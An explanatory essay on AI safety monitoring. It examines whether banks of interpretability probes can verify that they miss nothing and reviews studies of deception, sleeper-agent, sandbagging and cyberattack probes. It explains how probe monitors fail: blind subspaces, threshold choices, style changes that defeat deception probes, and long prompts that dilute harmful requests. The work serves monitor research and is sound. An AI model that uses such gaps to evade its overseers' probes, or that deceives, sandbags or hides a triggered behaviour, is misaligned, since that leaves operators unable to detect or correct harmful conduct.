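# Can interpretability probes verify their own sufficiency in conditions they were not designed for?

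## Probes and what it means for them to be sufficient

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a neural network and scores it for one property that the probe's builders chose in advance, such as deception, harmful intent, or the truth of a statement in the input. Probes began as a research tool. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces them to work on language processing from 2015, and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear classifier probe. Researchers at the time mostly wanted to know what information a given part of a network contained.

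Developers now also use probes to monitor deployed systems, including Google's Gemini. They do so largely because probes add little computation, since the monitored model already computes the internal activity that the probes read. An operator who relies on a set of probes for warnings needs to know whether something dangerous could go undetected by all of them. This is a stricter requirement than in research, where a linguist can still use a probe that misses some verbs.

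### Activations and linear probes

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network holds a vector called an activation, usually a list of several thousand numbers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds the outputs of an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron to the vector it receives (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention moves information between token positions, while the perceptron works on each position separately. The activation at the last word of a sentence can therefore carry information about the whole sentence. A model with 32 layers produces 32,000 activations for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and a probe that reads a single layer uses 1,000 of them.

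To build a probe, researchers first collect labelled examples. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case. Researchers ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and recorded the activations. They then fitted a linear classifier to predict from the activations which statements were true. The test statements were all unambiguously true or false, and the classifier labelled 94% of them correctly using preprocessed activations from layer 12.

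Fitting means finding a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in the activation, and an offset b. The probe's score for an activation h is then

s(h) = w·h + b

that is, each number times its weight, summed, plus the offset. Training adjusts w and b until the positive examples score high and the negative ones low. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with a network of three neurons whose average activation, over many texts about cats, is (0.8, 0, 0.35). Take that as w and let b be −0.5. An activation of (1, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.8 + 0 + 0.14 − 0.5, or 0.44. The middle neuron has a weight of zero, so its value could be 0.5 or 500 and the score would be the same.

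A probe scores each token, so a text with many tokens yields many scores. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages these scores, while other designs take the highest.

A probe's labels determine which concept it is trained to detect. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can probe only for concepts they have defined precisely enough to build a dataset, so probing does not reveal unexpected concepts. The range of training examples also affects what the probe detects. If a network represents cats as pets and cats as a biological family along different directions, a probe built only from texts about pets may respond weakly to a zoology paper about cats.

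### Thresholds and AUROC

Someone has to pick the threshold above which a probe's score counts as an alarm. The usual method is to decide what false alarm rate is acceptable, say 1%, run the probe on harmless material, and set the threshold at the score that 1% of this material exceeds. With a lower threshold, the probe detects more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

Researchers often report a probe's quality without reference to any threshold, by a figure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Five cases are enough to show the calculation:

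| Case | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | deceptive | 0.9 |
| B | honest | 0.6 |
| C | deceptive | 0.4 |
| D | honest | 0.3 |
| E | honest | 0.1 |

Two deceptive and three honest cases make six pairs of one deceptive and one honest case. Case A outscores all three honest cases, and case C outscores D and E but not B. The probe therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags A, misses C and flags no honest cases. If new conditions lower every score by 0.3, the order of the cases and the AUROC stay the same, but the probe no longer flags any case at the 0.7 threshold.

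Even without such a shift, AUROC gives little information about performance at any particular threshold. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials on numerical methods, notes that two classifiers with the same AUROC can differ at the one threshold that matters to the user. The gap can be large in practice. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could detect misleading reports to users from agents, meaning language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The study used a probe bank, a set of probes run together on the same model, and counted an alarm from any probe as an alarm from the bank. One probe scored falsification (a claim that the record of the task contradicts), another concealment of a material fact, and a third equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). The probes read the activations of an open model,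 GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of the agents' work, not the activations of the models that had written the reports.

On runs by Google's Gemini models, the falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a threshold that 1% of neutral turns exceed. It detected 21 when 2% of neutral turns exceeded the threshold, and all 37 at 5%. These false alarm rates apply to each turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. At the 5% rate, more than half of all harmless runs would trigger at least one alarm if turns were independent. Turns within a run probably resemble each other, which would lower that share, but an operator would still have many alarms to read.

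The full bank did worse than its best probe, detecting 14 of 39 deceptive runs at the 2% setting. This is probably because the three probes share one false alarm allowance, so each needs a higher threshold than it would alone. Adding probes to a bank can therefore make it miss more deceptive runs.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar gap for a monitor that combined activations with observable features of an agent's behaviour. On one dataset its AUROC was 0.957, but at a threshold certified for 5% false alarms it detected 64% of positive cases, short of the 80% requirement fixed beforehand. The activations were still useful, since adding them improved on the observable features alone. But a claim about what a bank of probes detects has to include the thresholds.

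### Design conditions and departures from them

Every figure so far was measured under a probe's design conditions, meaning the inputs, tasks and model version on which its builders trained and validated it. For the truth probe, the inputs were unambiguous statements, the task was to process statements supplied by someone else, and the model was Llama-3-8B as it stood at the time. Actual conditions can differ from these in four ways, each of which puts something different at risk.

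The inputs can change while the task and the model stay the same. The truth probe might be applied to ambiguous statements, statements in another language, or a claim buried in a long document. The model may still represent truth in such cases, but nobody has checked that w and the threshold still work.

The model may be doing *a different task*, such as booking a trip and reporting on the result. A truth probe may miss a deceptive report, because an agent can mislead a user with statements that are all true. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating factual truth and deception as the same target, because deception depends on what the agent had observed and on the context of its report.

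*A retrained model.* Further training changes the network's weights and therefore its activations. Barez and colleagues note that a probe fitted at one checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) degrades when applied to another. This can happen even if the model's behaviour stays the same. In the three-neuron example, suppose that retraining swaps the roles of the first two neurons and that the later weights adjust to match. The model's output is identical, but the activation that was (1, 0.5, 0.4) is now (0.5, 1, 0.4), and its probe score drops from 0.44 to 0.04. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves more generally that, under standard assumptions, two models that give the same output scores on every input have last-layer activations that differ by an invertible linear change of coordinates. A corrected probe for the new model therefore exists at that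 layer, but it may differ from the old w.

*A computation not present before.* The network may start to compute something it did not compute in the design conditions, either because it was retrained or, in principle, because an unusual input combines its existing parts in a new way. In the other departures, the property the probe was built for may still be present, with a signal that has moved or faded. A new computation may have no label, and therefore no probe. Barez and colleagues stress that a network's concepts need not match any category that people can readily name.

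The four often occur together, since a developer who updates a model may also open it to new users and new kinds of work. None of them produces an error message. Barez and colleagues list silent failure as an operational risk of interpretability tools. Their example is a monitor that misses dangerous activity because the features it tracks have become unreliable on new inputs. Such a monitor returns low scores, as a working monitor does when there is nothing to detect.

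### Four claims under one name

Someone who calls a set of probes sufficient may mean any of four things.

The most modest claim is accuracy on the test set. The truth probe's 94% and every AUROC above are claims of this sort. They cover the labelled cases the researchers held back and, with the usual statistical caution, other cases drawn from the same source.

A stronger claim is accuracy elsewhere, meaning that the probe still works when some condition differs from those it was designed for. Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing this on data that differs from the training data in ways relevant to the task. Such tests only cover the particular changes tested, so good results on long documents don't show whether the probe would work on a retrained model.

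Barez and colleagues call a component sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In the corresponding causal test for a probe, researchers add a multiple of w to the activation and observe whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. A probe that detects a behaviour well can still fail this test, since it may pick up leftover information that later layers never use. A probe can also pass the test and still miss cases of the behaviour. For example, pushing along one direction may reliably produce deceptive answers while the network has another route to deception that leaves the probe's score low. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for circuits, which are sets of connected network parts. A circuit may reproduce a behaviour on test examples and still leave out redundant pathways.

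The remaining claim is that the bank misses nothing relevant. This is the one an operator needs, and from here on the word *sufficiency*, used alone, refers to it: every internal state relevant to a stated risk, and reachable in stated conditions, pushes at least one probe over its threshold. In symbols, let R be the risk, C the conditions, and H(R, C) the set of internal states that are relevant to R and that the model can reach in C. A bank whose probes have scores s₁ to sₖ and thresholds τ₁ to τₖ is sufficient if

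for every h in H(R, C) there is some i with sᵢ(h) > τᵢ

where sᵢ reads whichever layer and token positions its builders chose. The important words are "for every". A single relevant state that leaves all the scores low is enough to make the claim false, however many others the bank detects.

A claim of sufficiency has a definite meaning only when both R and C are specified. Zhang and colleagues' bank addresses misleading reports. Suppose an agent leaks a customer's password and then truthfully tells the user so. None of the bank's three labels applies, so none of its three probes should fire. This is a failure of sufficiency if the stated risk is any serious harm to the customer, but not if it is deception. Widening C to include a new language, tool or model version can only add states to H(R, C), so it can make a sufficient bank insufficient but not the reverse.

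An operator could make any bank of probes sufficient by lowering its thresholds until every state raises an alarm, but the bank would then be worthless. A useful claim of sufficiency therefore also includes the thresholds and the false alarm rate at which it holds. Barez and colleagues ask for similar precision in reports on a model's internals. They would have an auditor report finding no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (a measure of influence on the output), rather than claim that none exists.

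A bank's own readings are the scores its probes return and the weights, offsets and thresholds behind them. They do not include labels for new cases, records of what the model went on to do, or results of interventions on the network. For a stated risk, stated conditions and an accepted rate of false alarms, the question is which of the four claims (accuracy on the test set, accuracy elsewhere, causal sufficiency, and sufficiency proper) these readings could establish, and which need information from outside the bank.

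## What a fixed set of probes can certify about itself

Without labels or interventions, the readings from a bank of probes cannot establish the bank's accuracy, on a test set or elsewhere, or its causal sufficiency. Whether they can establish sufficiency itself is less obvious. If every score from a large and varied bank stays low, an operator might reasonably infer that nothing relevant is happening in the model. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the scores leave out, which can be worked out exactly for linear probes with a little algebra.

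### The blind subspace

Take a bank of linear probes that all read the same layer, with weight vectors w₁ to wₖ. The kernel of a probe is the set of directions v for which w·v = 0. Lee and Kondor intersect the kernels of all the probes in a bank V and call the result the probe-invisible subspace, K(V). A shorter name is the blind subspace. It contains every direction v with wᵢ·v = 0 for all i, and moving an activation along such a direction changes no score:

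sᵢ(h + v) = wᵢ·h + wᵢ·v + bᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ = sᵢ(h)

The size of the move makes no difference. In the three-dimensional example below, every probe has an offset of zero and a threshold of 1, and each column gives the scores of the probe with that weight vector.

| Activation | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 5) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5 |
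| (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 |
| (−3, 0.1, 0) | −3 | 0.1 | −2.9 | 0 |

Suppose the bank starts with the probes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Its blind subspace is the third axis, so the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 5) get the same scores, although they are far apart.

Adding the probe (1, 1, 0) does not shrink the blind subspace, because its score is always the sum of the two scores the operator already has. It does add an alarm rule, since it fires on (0.7, 0.7, 0) where the other probes do not, but the operator could have written that rule using the two existing scores.

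Adding the probe (0, 0, 1) shrinks the blind subspace to the zero vector. Any change in the activation now changes at least one score, and (0.2, 0.1, 5) sets off an alarm.

A probe with weights (1, 0, 0.01) also technically removes the blind subspace, but it scores the first two activations 0.2 and 0.25, a difference that ordinary variation could easily exceed. Lee and Kondor warn about near-duplicate probes for this reason. Such probes barely enlarge the set of directions a bank responds to, so a bank's diversity matters more than its size.

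Real layers have far more than three dimensions. On a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a bank of 50 linear probes leaves at least 4,046 blind dimensions, and exactly that many if the 50 weight vectors are linearly independent. Eliminating the blind subspace at that one layer would take 4,096 linearly independent probes.

These figures may overstate the problem, because the number of blind dimensions does not measure how much computation occurs in them. Activations may hardly vary along most of the 4,046 blind dimensions, or later layers may not use them. But networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, so even a small blind subspace could carry something important. Coverage scores are meant to measure the activity itself instead of counting dimensions.

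The blind subspace is also specific to one layer. Later layers mix directions together, so a change that leaves every score at layer 12 unchanged may alter the score of a probe at layer 20. A bank that spans several layers can therefore distinguish two runs of the model unless every score matches at every layer and token.

### Visible changes and recognised states

The last activation in the table, (−3, 0.1, 0), sets off no probe, even with (0, 0, 1) added so that the bank has no blind directions. Its first score is 3.2 lower than that of (0.2, 0.1, 0), but the probes raise alarms only for high scores.

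A change is visible to a bank of probes if it alters at least one score. A relevant state is recognised if it pushes at least one probe over its threshold. Sufficiency requires the bank to recognise every relevant state. An empty blind subspace guarantees only that every change is visible, so a relevant state could still leave every probe below its threshold. The operator could add an alarm for unusually low scores, but the alarm would need a record of usual scores, and relying on that record would make the bank an anomaly detector.

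Probes can also fail to recognize a relevant state when the risk lies in a combination of properties. Lee and Kondor tested this by embedding two hidden values, each either −1 or +1, in a 64-dimensional space and training probes to tell whether the two values were equal. A linear probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.501, which is chance. A quadratic probe, which can also use squares and products of the numbers in the activation, reached 1.000. Two linear probes, one for each hidden value, would have distinguished all four combinations, but recognizing equality would still have required a rule for combining their outputs.

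They found a milder case in safety monitoring. One score measured how risky a user's prompt was, and another measured whether the response was a refusal. The task was to detect mismatches, where the model either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The best linear combination of the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and a quadratic rule with few parameters reached 0.976. So the two scores already contained most of the information needed to detect mismatches. But to fit either rule, someone first had to decide that mismatches matter and label examples of them.

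### Equal readings and added monitors

The blind subspace is a feature of linear probes, but the same limit applies to monitors of any kind. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes each observer by its partition, which sorts everything the observer might meet into cells of things it cannot tell apart. One example has twenty worked solutions to a problem, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a single digit as its final answer. A judge who reads only the final answer has ten cells, each holding one valid and one flawed solution, so no marking scheme based on the answer alone can separate the two.

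His central lemma is that anything an observer computes from its readings is constant within a cell. If two states x and y are in the same cell, they give the same reading, r(x) = r(y), so g(r(x)) = g(r(y)) for every function g. Anyone can check this proof quickly, so it matters little whether the preprint has passed peer review. The open questions are about where the lemma applies.

If a probe gives two inputs different scores, the model's activations on those inputs must differ, which proves that a distinction is present, though not necessarily the one the probe is labeled as detecting. If the scores are the same, the activations may be the same too, or they may differ in a way the probe doesn't register. Mahran concludes that a probe can prove a distinction absent only if it preserves all the information in the representation it reads, and even then only for that representation. An auditor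 who reports that a deception probe did not fire has therefore not ruled out an internal state relevant to deception.

Mahran's cells have sharp boundaries, whereas real readings are noisy, and he leaves open how far his results extend to graded cases. Noise mostly makes it harder for probes to distinguish states. Scores are seldom exactly equal, so an operator has to treat differences within the normal range as no difference, which merges more states. Averaging over many tokens can recover a small, steady shift in a score, but it can't detect a change that leaves the score exactly the same. An operator who logs only alarms merges even more states. For example, three probes with fixed thresholds can produce at most eight patterns of alarms, however many different activations there are.

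On Mahran's account, an observer also cannot tell from its own readings what it is blind to, because two merged states look just like one state met twice. A bank of linear probes has an advantage over observers in general, because anyone with its weights can compute K(V) and so certify how many blind directions the bank has at a layer and where they lie. However, the weights do not show whether the model uses any of those directions.

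Under the same framework, an added monitor helps only if it separates at least one pair of states that no existing monitor separates. In the example of the twenty solutions, a second judge who also reads only the final answer adds nothing, however careful. A judge who checks only whether the reasoning is valid sorts the solutions into just two cells, far fewer than the first judge does, but together the two judges can tell all twenty solutions apart. Mahran notes that software testers have long used a similar principle, dropping a test when the rest of the suite already covers everything it covers.

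For linear probes on one layer, the criterion can be checked from the weights. A new probe separates pairs of activations that the existing ones do not if its weight vector is not a weighted sum of theirs, or equivalently if adding it shrinks K(V). The probe (1, 1, 0) fails this test and (0, 0, 1) passes. In practice, the model must also be able to produce both activations in such a pair, so a probe along a direction in which activations never vary adds nothing.

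Being able to separate more cases also does not guarantee that a bank will detect more, as the three-probe bank for deceptive agents illustrates. The extra information helps only if the thresholds, or some other rule, use it.

### The self-certification argument

An operator might want to use a set of probes to certify that those same probes have missed nothing. A four-step argument shows why such a certificate is unreliable.

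1. A certificate that the bank issues about itself depends only on its scores.
2. States with equal scores therefore get equal certificates.
3. New conditions may bring a relevant state that scores exactly like a harmless one.
4. The certificate is then wrong for one of the two.

In the three-dimensional example with the original two probes, suppose that (0.2, 0.1, 0) occurs while an agent answers a routine question, and (0.2, 0.1, 5) occurs while it prepares to copy customer records to the wrong place. The probe scores are 0.2 and 0.1 in both cases, so an all-clear based on them would be right for the routine question but wrong for the copying. Withholding the all-clear in both cases would be wrong for the routine question.

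The same argument applies to the bank as a whole. Suppose two models produce identical scores under the same bank. The first reaches only harmless states, but the second reaches one that is relevant to the risk and sets off no alarm, so the bank is sufficient only for the first. The log of scores and the probes' weights, offsets and thresholds are the same in both cases. Any certificate based on them would therefore also be the same, and could not prove the bank either sufficient or insufficient.

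This argument limits what can be proved. It does not show that the bank is missing anything or that relevant states with harmless scores are common, which are empirical questions. The argument's strength depends on how well its premises hold.

### How far the premises hold

Runs with equal scores get equal certificates, because the certificate is a function of the scores. Making the certificate partly random doesn't help, since equal scores then lead to equal probabilities. A longer record helps somewhat. If the certificate draws on many layers and a whole conversation, a relevant run must match a harmless one on thousands of scores before the two become indistinguishable. Such a match is still possible, but it is rarer with a wide bank of probes than with a narrow one, which is a good reason to prefer the wide bank.

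The premise about new conditions is more doubtful, because an engineer can rule out the coincidence in a small enough system. A network of three neurons that are each on or off has eight internal states, and the engineer can list them, decide which are relevant and check that each relevant state sets off a probe. The same approach works for a larger model that only ever receives requests from a fixed list of a thousand. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues for sweeping limits on verification in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, but accepts that exhaustive search can settle a safety property for any one fixed, finite structure.

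Such a search is infeasible for free text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Even in the network with eight states, the engineer had to decide which states were relevant, and based that judgement on something other than the scores.

A designer could also restrict the network instead of its inputs. If the model passed on only the directions its probes read at some layer, later layers could not use anything in that layer's blind subspace. But a language model limited to 50 of 4,096 dimensions at that layer would probably work badly, and the bank could still fail to identify what passed through.

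With 4,096 independent probes, any two different activations at the layer differ in at least one score. This weakens the premise, but the problem remains because an activation's effect depends on the network's later weights. Two models with different later weights can produce the same activation at this layer and different behavior from it. The probes don't measure those weights, so the same scores can come from a dangerous model or a safe one.

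Detection also depends partly on luck, because a computation that no probe was built for may still change a direction that some probe reads. Take an activation of (0.9, 0.1, 0), again with the original two probes. If a new computation adds (0.2, 0, 5), the first probe's score rises to 1.1 and it fires. If the computation adds (−0.2, 0, 5), that score falls to 0.7 and neither probe fires. The probes' design doesn't favour either outcome. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a change in a random direction has on average only about 1.2% of its squared length in the directions that 50 independent probes read, so it would have to be large to move any score far.

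New computations need not point in random directions, though, and one result suggests that a fixed set of probes could detect one by chance. Lee and Kondor built a bank of eight probes for toxicity, sentiment and six kinds of harm, none of them privacy violations. They then trained a separate probe for privacy violations on the same model and transferred it to two other models, using only the directions that the bank reads. It still reached an AUROC of 0.68 on both, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 when they transferred it through the full activations. Lee and Kondor attribute such cases to correlation between the missing concept and concepts in the bank. The bank's directions therefore carried some information about privacy violations, but finding it took labelled examples, which an operator would not have for something unforeseen.

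A bank of probes can therefore detect computation outside its design, but an operator cannot rely on it to do so. An unexpected alarm deserves investigation, whatever the probe's label. How reassuring the absence of an alarm is depends on how often unfamiliar computations disturb known directions, which cannot be estimated from the scores.

### Checkers outside the bank

An operator can supplement the probe scores with labelled cases from the new conditions, interventions in the network, mathematical analysis of its weights, or a detector that compares activity with a trusted reference set. Any of these can distinguish network states that produce the same probe scores. But the certificate then no longer rests on the probes alone, and it is only as reliable as the added information.

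An outside check, like an added monitor, helps only if it can distinguish states that the bank of probes cannot. Some checks that look independent fail this test. For example, reviewers who read only the cases in which a probe fired learn how many alarms were false, but they never see the relevant cases in which no probe fired. Reading a random sample of cases in which no probe fired is much more informative, provided the reviewers can recognise the relevant ones.

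That proviso leads to a regress, because reviewers also have a partition. Certifying that their judgement is fine enough would take a sharper evaluator, whose own judgement would then need certifying. Mahran points out that this is a problem even if the chain is finite. With finitely many possible inputs, a sequence of ever sharper observers must eventually reach one that can tell every input apart, but no observer before that one can confirm that the sequence has reached it.

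Gumbau Mezquita derives a similar regress for AI systems that supervise other AI systems, since the last supervisor has no supervisor however many are added. His version assumes that each supervisor is Turing-complete, meaning that it could run any program given unlimited memory, and that it can rewrite itself freely. A fixed test applied to a frozen model has neither property, so Mahran's version is more relevant to probes.

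Because of the regress, every certificate rests on at least one unchecked assumption. Outside checks are still useful, because two checkers with different blind spots miss less together than either does alone, even though neither is certified. An operator can also at least state which checker nobody has checked.

### Undecidability and finite networks

Several authors support claims of this sort with theorems from logic. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) considers a verifier that receives the code of any AI model and must decide whether the model is aligned on every input. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no agent can contain a procedure that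 correctly decides, from any agent's code, whether that agent counts as artificial general intelligence, which the paper calls the impossibility of sound and complete self-certification.

The obstacle here differs from the one probes face, though the arguments sound similar. The certifier in these papers has the complete code but no method that always finishes with the right answer. For a bank of probes, the calculation is trivial, but the necessary information is missing. A hypothetical machine that could determine whether any program halts would escape the limit that Rice's theorem sets on ordinary algorithms. Given only the scores 0.2 and 0.1, that machine still couldn't distinguish (0.2, 0.1, 0) from (0.2, 0.1, 5), although reading the third number would be enough to tell them apart.

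Gödel's incompleteness theorems fit self-certification by probes even less well, because a bank of probes computes weighted sums and doesn't prove theorems. Gödel's results apply to any consistent formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. Such a system leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to logical frameworks for reasoning about general-purpose AI.

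These theorems may also not apply to the monitored network. A deployed model has fixed weights, stores its numbers with limited precision and accepts inputs up to a maximum length. It has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a computer could try them all. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* itself mentions the objection that a real computer with M bits of memory is a finite machine with 2^M states.

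Results on transformers support this. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether a given transformer encoder (here, a transformer that reads a text and accepts or rejects it) accepts at least one input. This question is undecidable for some idealised encoders. It becomes decidable for every class of encoder the paper considers if input length is limited, and limiting numerical precision has a similar effect.

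Some questions about a transformer are answerable in principle but take too long to answer in practice. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer with limited precision and inputs of any length. It shows that every such transformer is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, so basic questions about it always have a computable answer. But the automaton can be vastly larger than the transformer. A transformer whose size grows moderately with a number N can count up to 2^(2^N), which has 309 digits when N = 10. In the worst case, under standard assumptions, even deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input takes time that grows doubly exponentially with its size.

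For a finite network, the obstacle to complete verification is the amount of computation required, which varies from case to case. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reviews a range of such hardness results and rightly cautions that they describe the worst case and do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

Gumbau Mezquita replies to the appeal to finiteness that a system that rewrites itself could turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, and no algorithm can certify a safety property across all of them. This is a fair point, but the operator of a frozen model needs an answer only about that model. Retraining produces another finite network, which the operator can check in turn, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that each change calls for a new certificate. His theorem about change rules out a general method for predicting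 whether safety will survive an arbitrary self-modification. That matters for systems that modify themselves without waiting for a check, but it adds little to the case against self-certifying probes.

The result in his preprint that is closest to the problem with probes does not rely on Rice's or Gödel's theorems. It concerns a verifier that inspects a system's behaviour only on a fixed set of inputs. If someone alters the system so that it behaves harmfully on one input outside that set and exactly as before on all others, the verifier returns the same verdict. This is the behavioural counterpart of moving an activation along the blind subspace. Making the verifier faster would not prevent the mistake, but having it also inspect the altered input could, even if it were slow.

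## Known signals under changed conditions

The argument against self-certification leaves open how often probes miss something in practice. This is easiest to test when the relevant property is known and already has a probe, and only the conditions change. Researchers can then label examples from the new conditions and measure how much accuracy the probe has lost. Operators rarely have such labels, so it also matters whether they could detect the loss from the probe's scores alone.

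### Probes that transferred

Some probes work well outside their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta. One training dataset contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple roleplaying scenarios. The test cases included the model concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

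The probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The authors still call this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception", and the error rates support that judgement. An operator screening a million ordinary responses would have 10,000 false alarms to review, and the probe would still miss up to one in twenty deceptive responses.

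An earlier Anthropic post reported transfer from even less specific training data. It studied sleeper agents, which are models trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appears. The researchers built the probes from generic pairs, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. These pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the probes predicted the switch with AUROCs above 0.99. Deliberate training may have given these models an unusually sharp internal difference between their two modes, so the result may not carry over to harmful behaviour that arises by accident.

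*Legible Failures* (2026) reports a favourable result for a more mundane error, in which a model attaches a fact in its prompt to the wrong person or thing. On six models, a probe fitted once detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.10, whether the researchers changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of interfering material. When they combined two of these changes, the probe still did better on five of the six models.

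### A change of style

For other probes, a change of writing style destroyed the signal. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open Google models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 factual questions. A system prompt (instructions that precede a conversation) told the model to answer either honestly or falsely, and the probe read the activation at the last token of the answer. On held-out questions, every model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

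Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and academic prose, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 on the 1B model, 0.759 on the 4B, 0.609 on the 12B and 0.485 on the 27B, where the probes did no better than guessing. He attributes this to the probes having learned incidental differences in wording between honest and deceptive answers. He says style instructions overwrite those differences, and larger models follow such instructions more faithfully. This can happen without any harmful intent, such as when a user asks for pirate speech for fun.

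Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data to repair the probes for the 4B and 27B models, then tested on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B. Sarcasm remained the hardest, at 0.937 and 0.932. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data rather than anything fundamental about probes.

The repair probably contributed less than this suggests. In the same experiment, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.916 on the 4B model and 0.921 on the 27B, so the extra training data added only about 0.06. On the 27B model, the original probe had averaged 0.485 on the same four styles. Kumar attributes the difference between these two probes, both trained without the extra styles, to a change from layer 27 to layer 34. If that is right, most of the recovery came from the change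 of layer rather than the training data. Probes at both layers were almost perfect on answers in the original style, so a test under design conditions would not have shown which layer to use.

It is also unclear what the repaired probe detects. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer despite the instruction to give a false one. The original probe separated these cases from honest ones as well as it separated real lies, so it seems to respond to the instruction to deceive. Kumar accepts that the repaired probe may do the same more robustly.

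An operator would have had little chance of noticing the original failure. On the 27B model, a high score gave almost no information about whether an answer was deceptive, but it still fell within the usual scale. Kumar could measure the failure only because he knew which instruction the model had received.

### Longer prompts and different traffic

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on both short and much longer prompts. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, and the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000. The team made long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or within large amounts of ordinary code.

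A probe that averages its scores over all tokens fails on very long prompts because irrelevant tokens dilute the score of a harmful request. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores 0. The average is 1 in a prompt of 500 tokens, but 0.001 in a prompt of 500,000. An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight most. In a very long prompt, though, hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can each receive a little weight and together outweigh the request.

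The team tried several designs that depend on the highest score instead. One, from earlier work, keeps a running average that favours recent tokens and takes its peak. MultiMax, a new design, takes the highest-scoring token under each of several learned scoring rules and adds up the results. The rolling attention probe, also new, computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. The team also searched through about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. The table gives error rates for each approach.

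| Probe design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Linear, peak of running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
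| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

Both designs that average over the whole prompt missed most long attacks. Extra length does not dilute a maximum score, but it gives more harmless tokens a chance to score high, which probably explains the false alarms from MultiMax and the running average. Rolling attention is a compromise because it averages over ten tokens, which reduces the influence of a single stray token. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

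No design did best on every kind of traffic. The rolling attention probe the team selected still missed about a quarter of attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. The running-average probe missed only 5.4% of them, but raised alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The results were too uncertain for the team to establish which of its leading designs was best.

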